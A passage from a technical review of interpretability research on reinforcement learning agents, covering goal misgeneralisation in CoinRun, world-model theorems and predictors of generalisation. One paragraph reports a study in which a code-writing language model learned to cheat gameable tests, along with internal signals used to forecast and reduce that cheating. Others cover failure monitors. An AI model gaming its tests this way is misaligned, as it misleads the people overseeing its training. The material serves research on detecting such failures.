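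He also tried to repair a network by retraining it with added images that it had wrongly scored highly, now labelled as having zero reward. The retrained network predicted almost no reward for noise, but it still predicted only 0.03 for the jump up to the coin, and probes recovered the distance less accurately than before. Fixing the visible failure had not produced the missing concept, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the retrained network also had a higher test error, at 0.109.

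### Do these cases refute the diversity hypothesis?

In all these experiments, the layouts varied while some relation between objects stayed the same. The coin was always beside the end wall, and the character presumably usually reached it from about the same direction. Whether the moved-coin result counts against the diversity hypothesis depends on what Hilton and colleagues' coin feature detected.

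The coin feature may have detected coins wherever they were. That would count against the strict "only if" half of the hypothesis, because a readable coin feature emerged even though the coin's position in the level never varied. One could argue that the coin's background and surroundings varied enough. Either way, the policy made little use of the feature, so a person could have read it correctly and still predicted the wrong behaviour.

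If the feature instead detected a coin beside a wall, the hypothesis fits well, because coins were always beside a wall in training and the agent learned no general coin feature. But the feature's label would then be wrong, even though the agent had trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Raters who see only ordinary levels can't notice such a mistake, so features with the same flaw could have scored well in the experiment that varied the number of training levels. Measuring how the original feature responds to moved coins, in the version of the game the agent trained on, would show which account is right.

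The defence that CoinRun was not diverse "in the relevant way" is reasonable, but it came after the result. The agents' training counts as diverse enough by the measure that Hilton and colleagues suggested, which is a small generalisation gap. To make a prediction, the hypothesis would have to specify which relation varies. For example, it might predict that as the share of levels with random coins grows, the coin feature becomes cleaner and the policy depends on it more. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of these levels but compared only the agents' behaviour.

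Filan's networks also fit the hypothesis, since they failed where their training data had presumably varied little. They are weaker evidence about agents because a network that only predicts reward doesn't need to represent how to reach the coin, and because nobody scored their features for readability.

### Using a network's internals to catch the wrong goal

An agent's internal signs that a situation is unfamiliar can appear too late to stop it from pursuing the wrong goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent in CoinRun that had trained with the coin at the end of the level and could ask for help from an expert trained with randomly placed coins. In one set of methods, the agent asked when it was unsure which action to take. It mostly asked after it had made the mistake of going to the right-hand wall,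 where it found no coin.

They also trained an anomaly detector on the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer. This did better, but only about as well as asking for help at random. To find out how much better an ideal method could do, they trained two policies for deciding when to ask for help directly on the moved-coin levels. The policy given the screen image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's activations asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It seemed to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

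Trinh and colleagues infer from a single late layer that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which goes further than their evidence. Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature in a much earlier layer, and later layers can lose that information if the policy doesn't need it. A helper may also ignore information it could have used. Probing every layer for a visible coin would test the inference more directly.

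People would not need to search for hidden features in a policy they could read in full. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree as the policy. In its case study, the agent trains in a small grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves, then is tested on levels that place both at random. Readers can check whether any of the tree's rules refer to the goal's position. This is the most direct recent use of interpretability against goal misgeneralisation, but the environment was designed to provoke the failure, and a tree that took images as input would be much harder to read.

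The available results for larger networks concern related problems. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a robot policy's sparse-autoencoder features depart from their pattern in successful attempts. On one policy its AUROC was 0.991, meaning that a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success 99.1% of the time. Using the full activations instead gave an AUROC of 0.988 and twice as many false alarms. The method learns from recorded failures as well as successes, and an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal might not resemble any of the recorded failures.

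The monitor also keeps a feature's name only if the name still fits on attempts that weren't used to choose it. Even this check wouldn't have caught a mistaken coin label, because the coin would still have been beside a wall in new CoinRun levels.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tried to forecast reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training reward without doing the task. This differs from goal misgeneralisation, where the training reward is correct and the failure comes later. They trained a language model to write programs and rewarded it for passing tests that it could cheat. At intervals, they asked the model to assess a fixed set of solutions, including whether each was correct and whether the tests would accept it. A score based on its answers crossed a chosen threshold about 40 training steps before cheating became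 frequent.

Activity along certain directions in the model's activations rose slightly before cheating rose in its answers, and removing those directions lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points. But Beigi and colleagues found the directions at step 200, after sustained cheating had begun at around step 164, and then applied them to earlier versions of the model. The directions were therefore found too late to warn anyone monitoring that run. To be useful during training, directions taken from one run would have to give the same early warning in another.

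A simpler alternative to any forecast based on internals is to predict an agent's goals from its training history, as Brown and Young (2026) do in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, some with one goal and others with two in succession, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. The choices were fairly consistent. In the 108 agents used for this test, scores fitted to some of an agent's choices correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object it would reach more often.

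To predict these preferences in advance, they describe each object by a list $\phi$ of features, with 1 for those it has and 0 for the rest. A matrix $S$ expresses how readily agents learn to value each feature. If the agent starts with no preferences and trains on a goal $\phi_g$, the model gives any other object $\phi'$ the value

$$v(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2},$$

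where $1/\tau$ is the value of the goal itself. Suppose $S$ gives shapes a weight of 2 and colours a weight of 1, with no interaction between features. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has 4/5 of the goal's value and a red ring has 1/5, so the agent should prefer the blue cross.

This model, which has 57 parameters shared by all the agents, predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, its parameters may not apply in other settings. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines chose by colour. Researchers could compare the two approaches on Brown and Young's agents by fitting a second model to the agents' activations in the training mazes. Measuring activations would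 be worth the extra work if it improved the predictions, especially for agents whose training history is too long or too poorly recorded for a model of this kind.

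## Theoretical reasons to expect recoverable structure in general agents

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from experiments on particular agents, and it is hard to know how much of it applies to other agents. Theorems are more general because they cover every agent that meets their conditions. Two recent theorems imply that a system which is good at enough different tasks must contain certain information about its environment, whatever its architecture. But people might still be unable to find that information by inspecting the network, and experiments on networks that draw pictures suggest that a network can perform perfectly even when its internal structure is disorganised.

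### Recovering a world model from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal as well as observations. Its environment has a finite number of states, and taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities. They assume that the agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and never chooses at random.

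The simplest goals are to reach some state immediately, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these in order or offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine by following these steps, or find an engineer". The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal up to that depth,

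$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible agent succeeds}).$$

If the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, for example, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must achieve it at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can compute an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ whose error satisfies

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

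The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if its guarantee extends to long enough sequences. However, the error for a rare transition can be large compared with its probability, so the agent may encode little about such transitions.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7 and then swings shut, and a researcher wants to learn this number from the robot's behaviour. The researcher gives the robot a goal, which it achieves if it presses a green button and the door then opens at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or if it presses a red button and the door then opens more than $k$ times. The robot can't change the probability that a push opens the door, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome.

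| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Red |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Red |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Green |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at $k = 7$, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7, and it is luck that this matches the true value exactly. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21 (one sub-goal for the button and two for each push), and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145 at that depth. With a hundred pushes, the bound falls to 0.046.

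A robot with $\delta = 0.2$ would still have to switch at 7, because choosing the worse button at 6 or 7 would lower its performance too much. With $\delta = 0.5$ it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

The result depends on goals that take several steps. If every goal concerns only the next state, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. A robot that knows pushing a door is more likely to work than pulling it will choose correctly whether pushing works 70% of the time or 7%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent with only one-step goals need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

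A simplified version of the procedure was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 random steps, the average error was 0.066 when the goals had a depth of up to 10, and 0.031 when they had a depth of up to 600. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, it was 0.155 even with the deepest goals. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. However, these agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit model, so the test shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

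### Random policies and hidden states

Most of the game agents described earlier sample their actions from a probability distribution, and many environments hide part of their state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

Randomness lets an agent hedge. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the green and red buttons always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, so its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta$ to be below one half. If $p$ is the transition probability and the goal involves $m$ attempts, the error is at most

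$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For the door with a hundred pushes and $\delta = 0.2$, this gives 0.081, compared with 0.051 for an agent that never acts at random.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, so its only decision is which button to press at the start. To choose correctly, it must know how often the door opens, but not where it is. If the goals referred to what the robot observes, a robot that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow solutions might also make the result false.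 This matters for agents like those in CoinRun, which train with a discount factor.

The extension also uses much simpler goals. In the original procedure, the bet on ten pushes covers all 1,024 possible sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes needs only two sequences at a time: the door opens $r$ times in a row, or it stays shut $s$ times in a row. The best possible chances of achieving these two goals are $p^r$ and $(1-p)^s$ respectively. A perfect robot would prefer betting on three openings in a row (0.343) to betting on one failure (0.3), and betting on one failure to betting on four openings in a row (0.240). These two choices imply that $p^3 \ge 1-p$ and $p^4 \le 1-p$, so $p$ lies between 0.682 and 0.725.

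### The model in the policy and the model in the network

A robot could pass all these tests with a lookup table that lists the right button for each value of $k$. The number 0.7 would not appear in the table, although anyone could work it out from the point where the entries change from red to green. The theorem allows this because it is about what the policy does, not how the network computes it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

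They also argue that the activations of any such agent must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is reasonable if it refers to the activations across many different goals. For any single goal, however, the activations only have to determine one choice, which shows only that the probability is likely to be above or below some value. A linear probe also needs the information to be present in one layer, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

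Unlike probing, querying the policy requires no access to the network, and the same procedure works for any architecture. Richens and colleagues also point out that with a trained probe, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in the combination of the two. However, a probe may find knowledge that an agent has but fails to act on, for instance because it plans badly. Editing the activations, as researchers did with the Sokoban agents' plans, also gives evidence about the network's mechanism that querying cannot provide.

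The recovered model might not be readable either. The procedure estimates one probability for each combination of state, action and next state, and the small test environment has 2,000 of these. CoinRun would have astronomically many, and a list that long would explain very little to a person even if someone could compute it.

### Varied goals and varied layouts

The theorem is about an agent that handles many goals in one environment, whereas the CoinRun experiment varied the level layouts and kept the goal the same. A CoinRun agent has no goal input, so a researcher can't offer it a choice between two goals.

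An agent with a single goal can also ignore much of its environment. The agents that ran past the moved coin had never needed to represent the effect of touching a coin. An agent that sometimes had to collect the coin, sometimes avoid it and sometimes stop at the wall would have to distinguish these outcomes. Variety in goals might therefore produce features that variety in layouts does not. An experiment could separate the two effects by training agents on every combination of number of layouts and number of goals, then scoring their features.

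For changes in the environment itself, the closest result is an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024). They proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, that is, a model of which variables influence which. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to these changes takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a fixed environment. But the 2024 theorem applies only to agents that do well under all of the changes, and the CoinRun agents failed when only the coin moved.

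### How many tasks make a variable readable

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) is closer to interpretability, because its theorem concerns how a network represents information. The paper describes the world by $D$ numbers called latent variables, such as a fruit's ripeness and calorie content. A system receives noisy observations of these variables, scrambled by a fixed function, and has to answer several yes-or-no questions about them at once. Each question corresponds to a straight boundary in the space of latent variables, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other.

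The theorem has four main conditions:

- There are at least as many questions as latent variables.
- The boundaries face in enough different directions to span the whole space.
- The observations contain noise.
- The system gives the correct probability for each answer.

The system's internal state must then contain the best available estimate of every latent variable. If the outputs pass through a sigmoid or a similar function, a linear probe can read these estimates, at least approximately. Vafidis and colleagues call such a representation abstract, and they call it disentangled if the directions for different variables are also at right angles. The theorem guarantees right angles only when the boundaries are random and there are many more questions than variables. ("Entangled" has its usual meaning here, unlike in the robot-arm study by Dai and colleagues, where it referred to overlap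 between test conditions.)

When a system's estimate is noisy, its probability of answering "yes" to a question depends on how far the estimate is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Suppose there are two latent variables, and the system must judge whether $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ and $0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2$ are above zero. After it averages its observations, the remaining noise in its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2. If it answers "yes" to the first question with probability 0.903, the estimate is 1.3 standard deviations, or 0.26, on the "yes" side of that boundary. If it answers "yes" to the second with probability 0.816, the estimate is 0.18 on the "yes" side of the other boundary. Only the point $x_1 = 0.3$, $x_2 = 0.1$ fits both distances, whereas a whole line of points would fit the answer to a single question. Without noise, both probabilities would be 1, which would show only which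 side of each boundary the point is on.

In general, the estimate $\mu$ after $t$ observations is

$$\mu(t) = (C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat Y(t)\big) + b\right),$$

where the rows of $C$ are the directions the boundaries face, $b$ lists their offsets, $\hat Y$ lists the probabilities, $\sigma$ is the noise in one observation, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

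Vafidis and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks and GPT-2-style transformers. In a test with two latent variables, they fitted a linear probe to a recurrent network's activations for three quarters of the latent space and tested it on the remaining quarter. The median $r^2$ was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a probe fitted to the whole space. The network had trained on all four quarters, so only the probe was new to the last one. The result therefore shows that the network represents the variables in the same way throughout the space, but not that it performs well in unfamiliar situations.

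With more latent variables, the probes did badly when there were fewer tasks than variables and improved once the numbers were equal. From that point the transformers were almost perfect, while the recurrent networks often needed more tasks. A recurrent network trained without noise did not form a two-dimensional map of the variables, and one trained on three tasks with extra noise did about as well as one trained on twelve. But noise may not always be necessary in practice. According to Vafidis and colleagues, Johnston and Fusi found in 2023 that feedforward networks trained on many tasks develop abstract representations without it.

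These results support a version of the "if" half of the diversity hypothesis, with "diverse enough" defined in advance by comparing the number of tasks with the number of latent variables. That definition is difficult to apply to game agents. The networks learned from correct answers to every question at once, whereas a reinforcement learning agent usually pursues one goal at a time. Vafidis and colleagues note that tasks performed one at a time, depending on context, typically don't lead to disentangled representations. CoinRun also has only one task and many latent variables, including the positions of the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover its agents.

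Individual neurons in these networks responded to mixtures of both variables, so they would have been hard to label one by one, although a probe could separate the variables almost perfectly. In the CoinRun agent, by contrast, the readable features were close to single channels, which the theorem gives no reason to expect.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can perform well even when its internal structure is badly organised. They call this problem fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles a single concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each used in different contexts. "Entangled" means that mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another.

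Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Each hidden neuron's activations also form an image, which shows everything the neuron does. One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from sets of random variations. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network an equivalent architecture and random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull. Its picture looks identical to the original.

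In the Picbreeder network, most of the neuron images are symmetrical, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neuron images are irregular patchworks, and the left and right sides don't match until the output layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink, while changing single weights in the trained network only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other pictures, and in networks with a more standard activation function.

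The trained network might be well organised along directions that don't line up with single neurons, like the networks Vafidis and colleagues studied. Kumar and colleagues tested for this by using principal component analysis to look at the activations along other directions, and by changing the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disorganised. This makes such organisation less likely, although both tests could miss a more complicated arrangement.

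The two networks give practically the same answer to every possible input, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. A procedure that only queries a policy, like that of Richens and colleagues, would have the same limitation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a gap between observation and intervention, where two representations can match on all the observed data but differ once someone changes something inside.

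The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent. Picbreeder also grew its networks gradually from very simple ones, and its visitors may have favoured symmetrical pictures. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, working towards a fixed target picture without human choices, produced networks much more bloated than Picbreeder's. They suspect that aiming directly at a target matters more than the choice of algorithm.

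The trained skull is weak counter-evidence to the diversity hypothesis. The network learned only one picture, much like an agent trained on a single level, so the hypothesis would predict unreadable features. The Picbreeder skull is harder to reconcile with the "only if" half, since its features are readable although it also draws only one picture. A defender could answer that its ancestors drew a series of different pictures and that symmetry appeared long before the skull did. Variety over the course of training would then count as diversity even if the final task has none.

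Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network learned two skulls, then four, then eight and eventually trillions. They leave open whether it would at some point adopt a single representation of symmetry or just accumulate more fragments while its error fell. The experiment would closely parallel the one on CoinRun levels, with the advantage that every neuron's full behaviour is visible.

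Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is less direct. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got a similar sum with chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues say it may have learned a single method of adding, or may just have covered more cases with separate methods. Behaviour alone can't test the idea of fracture if failures count as evidence for it but their disappearance doesn't count against it.

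Research on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello is more informative because it examined the model's internals. The model's activations represented the state of the board, but it computed this state using many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved on a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied. A probe for the board state would succeed, so a researcher could easily conclude that the model had learned the rules of the game in a general form.

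Kumar and colleagues suggested that better representations might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. In November 2026, a follow-up partly by the same researchers showed that gradient descent can get closer than they had thought. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network to compress the activations of the first through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild them. The first network then minimises

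$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the error the second network makes when it rebuilds those activations and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. On a picture of a butterfly, networks trained with the penalty had visibly more regular neuron images than one trained without it, and drew nearly the same picture.

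The training data was identical, so the difference in readability came from the training objective alone. Sheppard and colleagues judged the butterfly networks by eye, but they also measured how quickly a small transformer learned division modulo 97 well enough to solve problems it hadn't trained on. Adding the penalty to weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, cut the number of training steps needed to about a twelfth. Neither task involves an agent acting in an environment, and the per-neuron version of the penalty becomes impractical when there are very many possible inputs, as in a video game.

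## Internal measurements as predictors of generalisation

The simplest way to find out how an agent performs on new levels is to test it on some. A measurement taken inside the network would be more useful when such a test is impossible, for instance because nobody knows what the new situations will look like. Several groups have looked for such measurements, but most of them wanted to predict performance accurately, and a measurement can do that without helping anyone understand what the network does.

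### What a fair test requires

Work on image classifiers shows that a measure can easily seem to predict generalisation better than it does. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) point out that most papers proposing a measure had tested it on only a few networks. They trained more than 10,000 networks with systematically varied training settings, tested over 40 measures, and found that some failed surprisingly.

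A common score for such measures, used for example in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), is Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of networks and checks whether the measure puts them in the same order as their generalisation gaps:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Ten networks form 45 pairs. If a measure orders 36 of them correctly and 9 wrongly, $\tau$ is 27/45, or 0.6.

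A high $\tau$ may show only that a measure varies with the amount of training data. If half the agents trained on 100 levels and half on 10,000, any measure that differs between the two groups will predict the generalisation gap. *Flatness After All?* (2025) reports a $\tau$ of 0.84 for a measure that roughly counts the directions in which a small change to an image classifier's weights sharply changes its error. The classifiers had trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 images, and the number of images alone would presumably predict part of the gap.

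For agents, a fair test has four requirements:

- It covers many agents.
- The agents have about the same training score, so that the measure can't succeed by detecting which of them learned to play.
- It makes predictions for agents that played no part in choosing or fitting the measure.
- It compares the measure with simple baselines, such as the training score, the number of training levels and the length of training.

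The second requirement is easy to meet by stopping training once each network reaches a set level of performance. *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024) compares networks once their training error has reached a set threshold. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, saved each maze agent as soon as it had reached the goal within 100 steps in 100 consecutive episodes. They attribute the inconsistency of their first results to poorly trained agents.

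Wang and colleagues froze the lower layers of these agents and measured how quickly a new value function, built on top, learned to reach each of 173 goal positions. They did this for 150 sets of frozen layers, and compared them with untrained layers, the raw image and an agent that learned from scratch. The layers that transferred best had medium levels of sparsity, meaning that a moderate share of their features was active at once. A property like this can matter a great deal and still correlate weakly with success, because too much is as bad as too little. The ranking also depended on the new task. Many networks with a standard activation function did very well on goals near the original one and worse than learning from scratch on distant ones. (All the agents trained further on the new goals, so this is not zero-shot generalisation.)

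### Predicting from the weights

In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) tried to predict an agent's average reward on new levels from its weights alone. They used PPO to train small, fully connected networks on two games. In Minigrid, a grid-world maze, each agent trained on a single level for 2 million steps and then played 1,000 new ones. In CoinRun, 3,000 agents each trained on 20 levels for 150,000 steps and then played 500 new ones.

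They built two predictors. One is a convolutional network that treats the agent's weights as an image. The other receives only summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance, minimum, maximum and quartiles of the weights. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual reward.

| Predictor's input | Minigrid | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.941 | 0.423 |
| Summary statistics | 0.885 | 0.568 |

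A correlation of 0.568 means that the predictions account for about 32% of the variation between CoinRun agents.

Moulin and colleagues then used the second predictor during training. If $G(\theta)$ is its forecast for an agent with weights $\theta$, the new training loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - 0.5\,G(\theta),$$

so training now also favours weights with a good forecast. The predictor itself stays fixed, since otherwise training could lower the loss by making its forecasts more flattering. They trained 30 agents with each version of PPO in each game. On average, those with the extra term earned more on new levels throughout training.

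The study has many agents but doesn't hold their training scores equal. Each agent trained for 150,000 steps, which is only 1,500 episodes at about 100 steps an episode, whereas Cobbe and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 256 million steps. Many of the 3,000 agents may barely have learned to play. As a network learns, its weights move further from their random starting values, which changes their variance and extremes, so the predictor could do well by detecting how much each agent had learned. The training score would also measure this and is easy to record. Comparing the two as predictors would show whether the weights add any information.

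The evidence for the improved training has a similar gap, because Moulin and colleagues compared their method only with standard PPO. The method's extra term depends only on summary statistics of the weights, so it may work much like weight decay. The gain on new levels would still be useful in that case.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not explain an agent's behaviour. A positive correlation between the variance of the third layer's weights and reward does not show how the agent responds to coins or buzzsaws. The useful statistics also differed between the games, coming from all three layers in Minigrid but not from the first layer in CoinRun. A new game would therefore need a new predictor and a new collection of trained agents, even though a few hundred test episodes measure the same score directly. The method would be more useful if it could forecast performance on out-of-distribution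 levels, such as those with a moved coin, but Moulin and colleagues did not try this.

### What the actor and the critic encode

A measure can have a clear meaning without describing individual features. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Garcin, McInroe and colleagues measured how much an agent's activations reveal about which training level it is in. An agent needs this information if it has memorised its levels, but mostly doesn't if it plays by general rules.

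They used mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For activations $Z$ and training level $L$,

$$I(Z;L) = \sum_{z,l} p(z,l)\,\log\frac{p(z,l)}{p(z)\,p(l)}.$$

The mutual information between the activations and the level is zero if the two are unrelated. It equals the logarithm of the number of levels if the activations always identify the level and all levels are equally likely. Garcin and colleagues estimated three other quantities in the same way: information about future reward, about the action taken between two consecutive steps, and about which activations follow which.

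One study compared agents whose actor and critic share layers with agents that have a separate network for each. The table shows how the measurements changed for PPO agents on Procgen when the networks were separate.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Training level | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Action taken between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Next step's activations | −96% | +324% |

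Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To choose well, the actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic has to predict all future reward, which depends on how many parts are left, and that number differs between levels. The value function is therefore more specific to the level than the policy is. This strengthens the earlier doubt about whether the CoinRun ratings, which were based on the value function, also describe the policy.

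The study also links level information to the generalisation gap. If $|L|$ is the number of training levels and no value is larger than $D/2$ in size, then

$$\text{GenGap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ stands for the actor's activations. In CoinRun the coin pays 10, so $D$ is 20. With 200 training levels and an $I(Z_A;L)$ of 2.5, the gap can be at most 3.2. Cutting the information by 20% lowers this limit only to 2.8. With 100,000 levels, the limit is 0.3 even if the activations identify every level perfectly, so the number of levels matters far more here than what the actor encodes.

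The limit is only an upper bound on the gap, so the actual gap may be smaller. A network that ignores its input has no level information and no gap, but it can't play. An ideal actor may have some level information that does no harm. Suppose that 10% of parts are defective in one level and 50% in another, and that the agent spends equal time in each. The two-state actor is in its "reject" state more often in the second level, which gives an $I(Z_A;L)$ of 0.10 nats out of a possible 0.69.

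The experiments support this, because level information and scores often did not change together. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, improved scores on both training and new levels for all three algorithms in the study, but barely changed any of the four measurements. Phasic Policy Gradient, an extension of PPO that also trains the actor's network to predict value, increased the actor's level information and still improved performance. By contrast, a training objective that arranges activations according to differences in value mostly raised level information and lowered scores.

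These results compare training methods rather than forecast how well individual agents will generalise. Measurements made on an agent's own play also partly reflect which observations it collected. Separating the actor and critic networks raised the actor's information about future reward by 37%, although nothing trained the actor to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the critic, which influenced where the agent went and so led it to collect observations containing more of this information. A study that compares agents should therefore also measure them all on the same frames.

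### A readable pattern that forecasts behaviour

The closest thing to a fair test of an interpretable measure comes from small networks similar to language models. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested correctly, or did neither, so a network could succeed by counting brackets or by checking that they nest. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. The out-of-distribution test used strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but don't nest correctly.

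Li and colleagues used only ordinary strings to look for attention heads that distinguish positions where too many brackets have closed from other positions. An attention head sets how much each earlier symbol contributes to the network's output. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most of the test strings. Of all the networks that did so, 68% had such a head.

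The 96% should be compared with a baseline, because nesting was common. Only 2% of the two-layer networks leaned strongly towards counting, so guessing "nesting" every time would often have been right. But the link also held within the two-layer and three-layer networks separately, and adding attention patterns gave better predictions than the training settings alone. In a second experiment, 79 networks turned English statements into questions. The presence of a head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary predicted that a network followed the grammatical rule, with 76% precision and 85% recall.

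Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. Networks with one type of bracket-tracking head then followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but networks with the other, more common type followed it more. This second pattern was a good sign that a network had learned nesting, even though it interfered with following the rule. A feature can therefore help predict behaviour without causing it, and researchers who relied only on an editing experiment would have discarded a useful predictor.

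The same edit lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had substantial effects on the unusual strings. Hilton and colleagues tested their edited CoinRun agents on ordinary levels, so we may learn little from those results about which features matter when the coin moves.

This method could also work for agents that have equal training scores but different goals. CoinRun agents trained with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels might be such a case, if some learned to seek the coin and others the wall. But the bracket task is far simpler than CoinRun, and Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules before they examined the models' internals.

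### What people understand in image models

None of these studies tested whether people understood a feature. The best evidence on that question still comes from image classifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from scale in their forced-choice test, but the scores of around 80% apply only to the images that activate a unit most and least. When they asked about slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply in both networks they tested. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most without understanding how it behaves in general.

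Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the forced-choice test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another because they could use the least activating examples to rule out the wrong answer. The ranking of the two networks reversed when their scores were measured against these baselines. A forced-choice test of game agents would need the same control for every agent.

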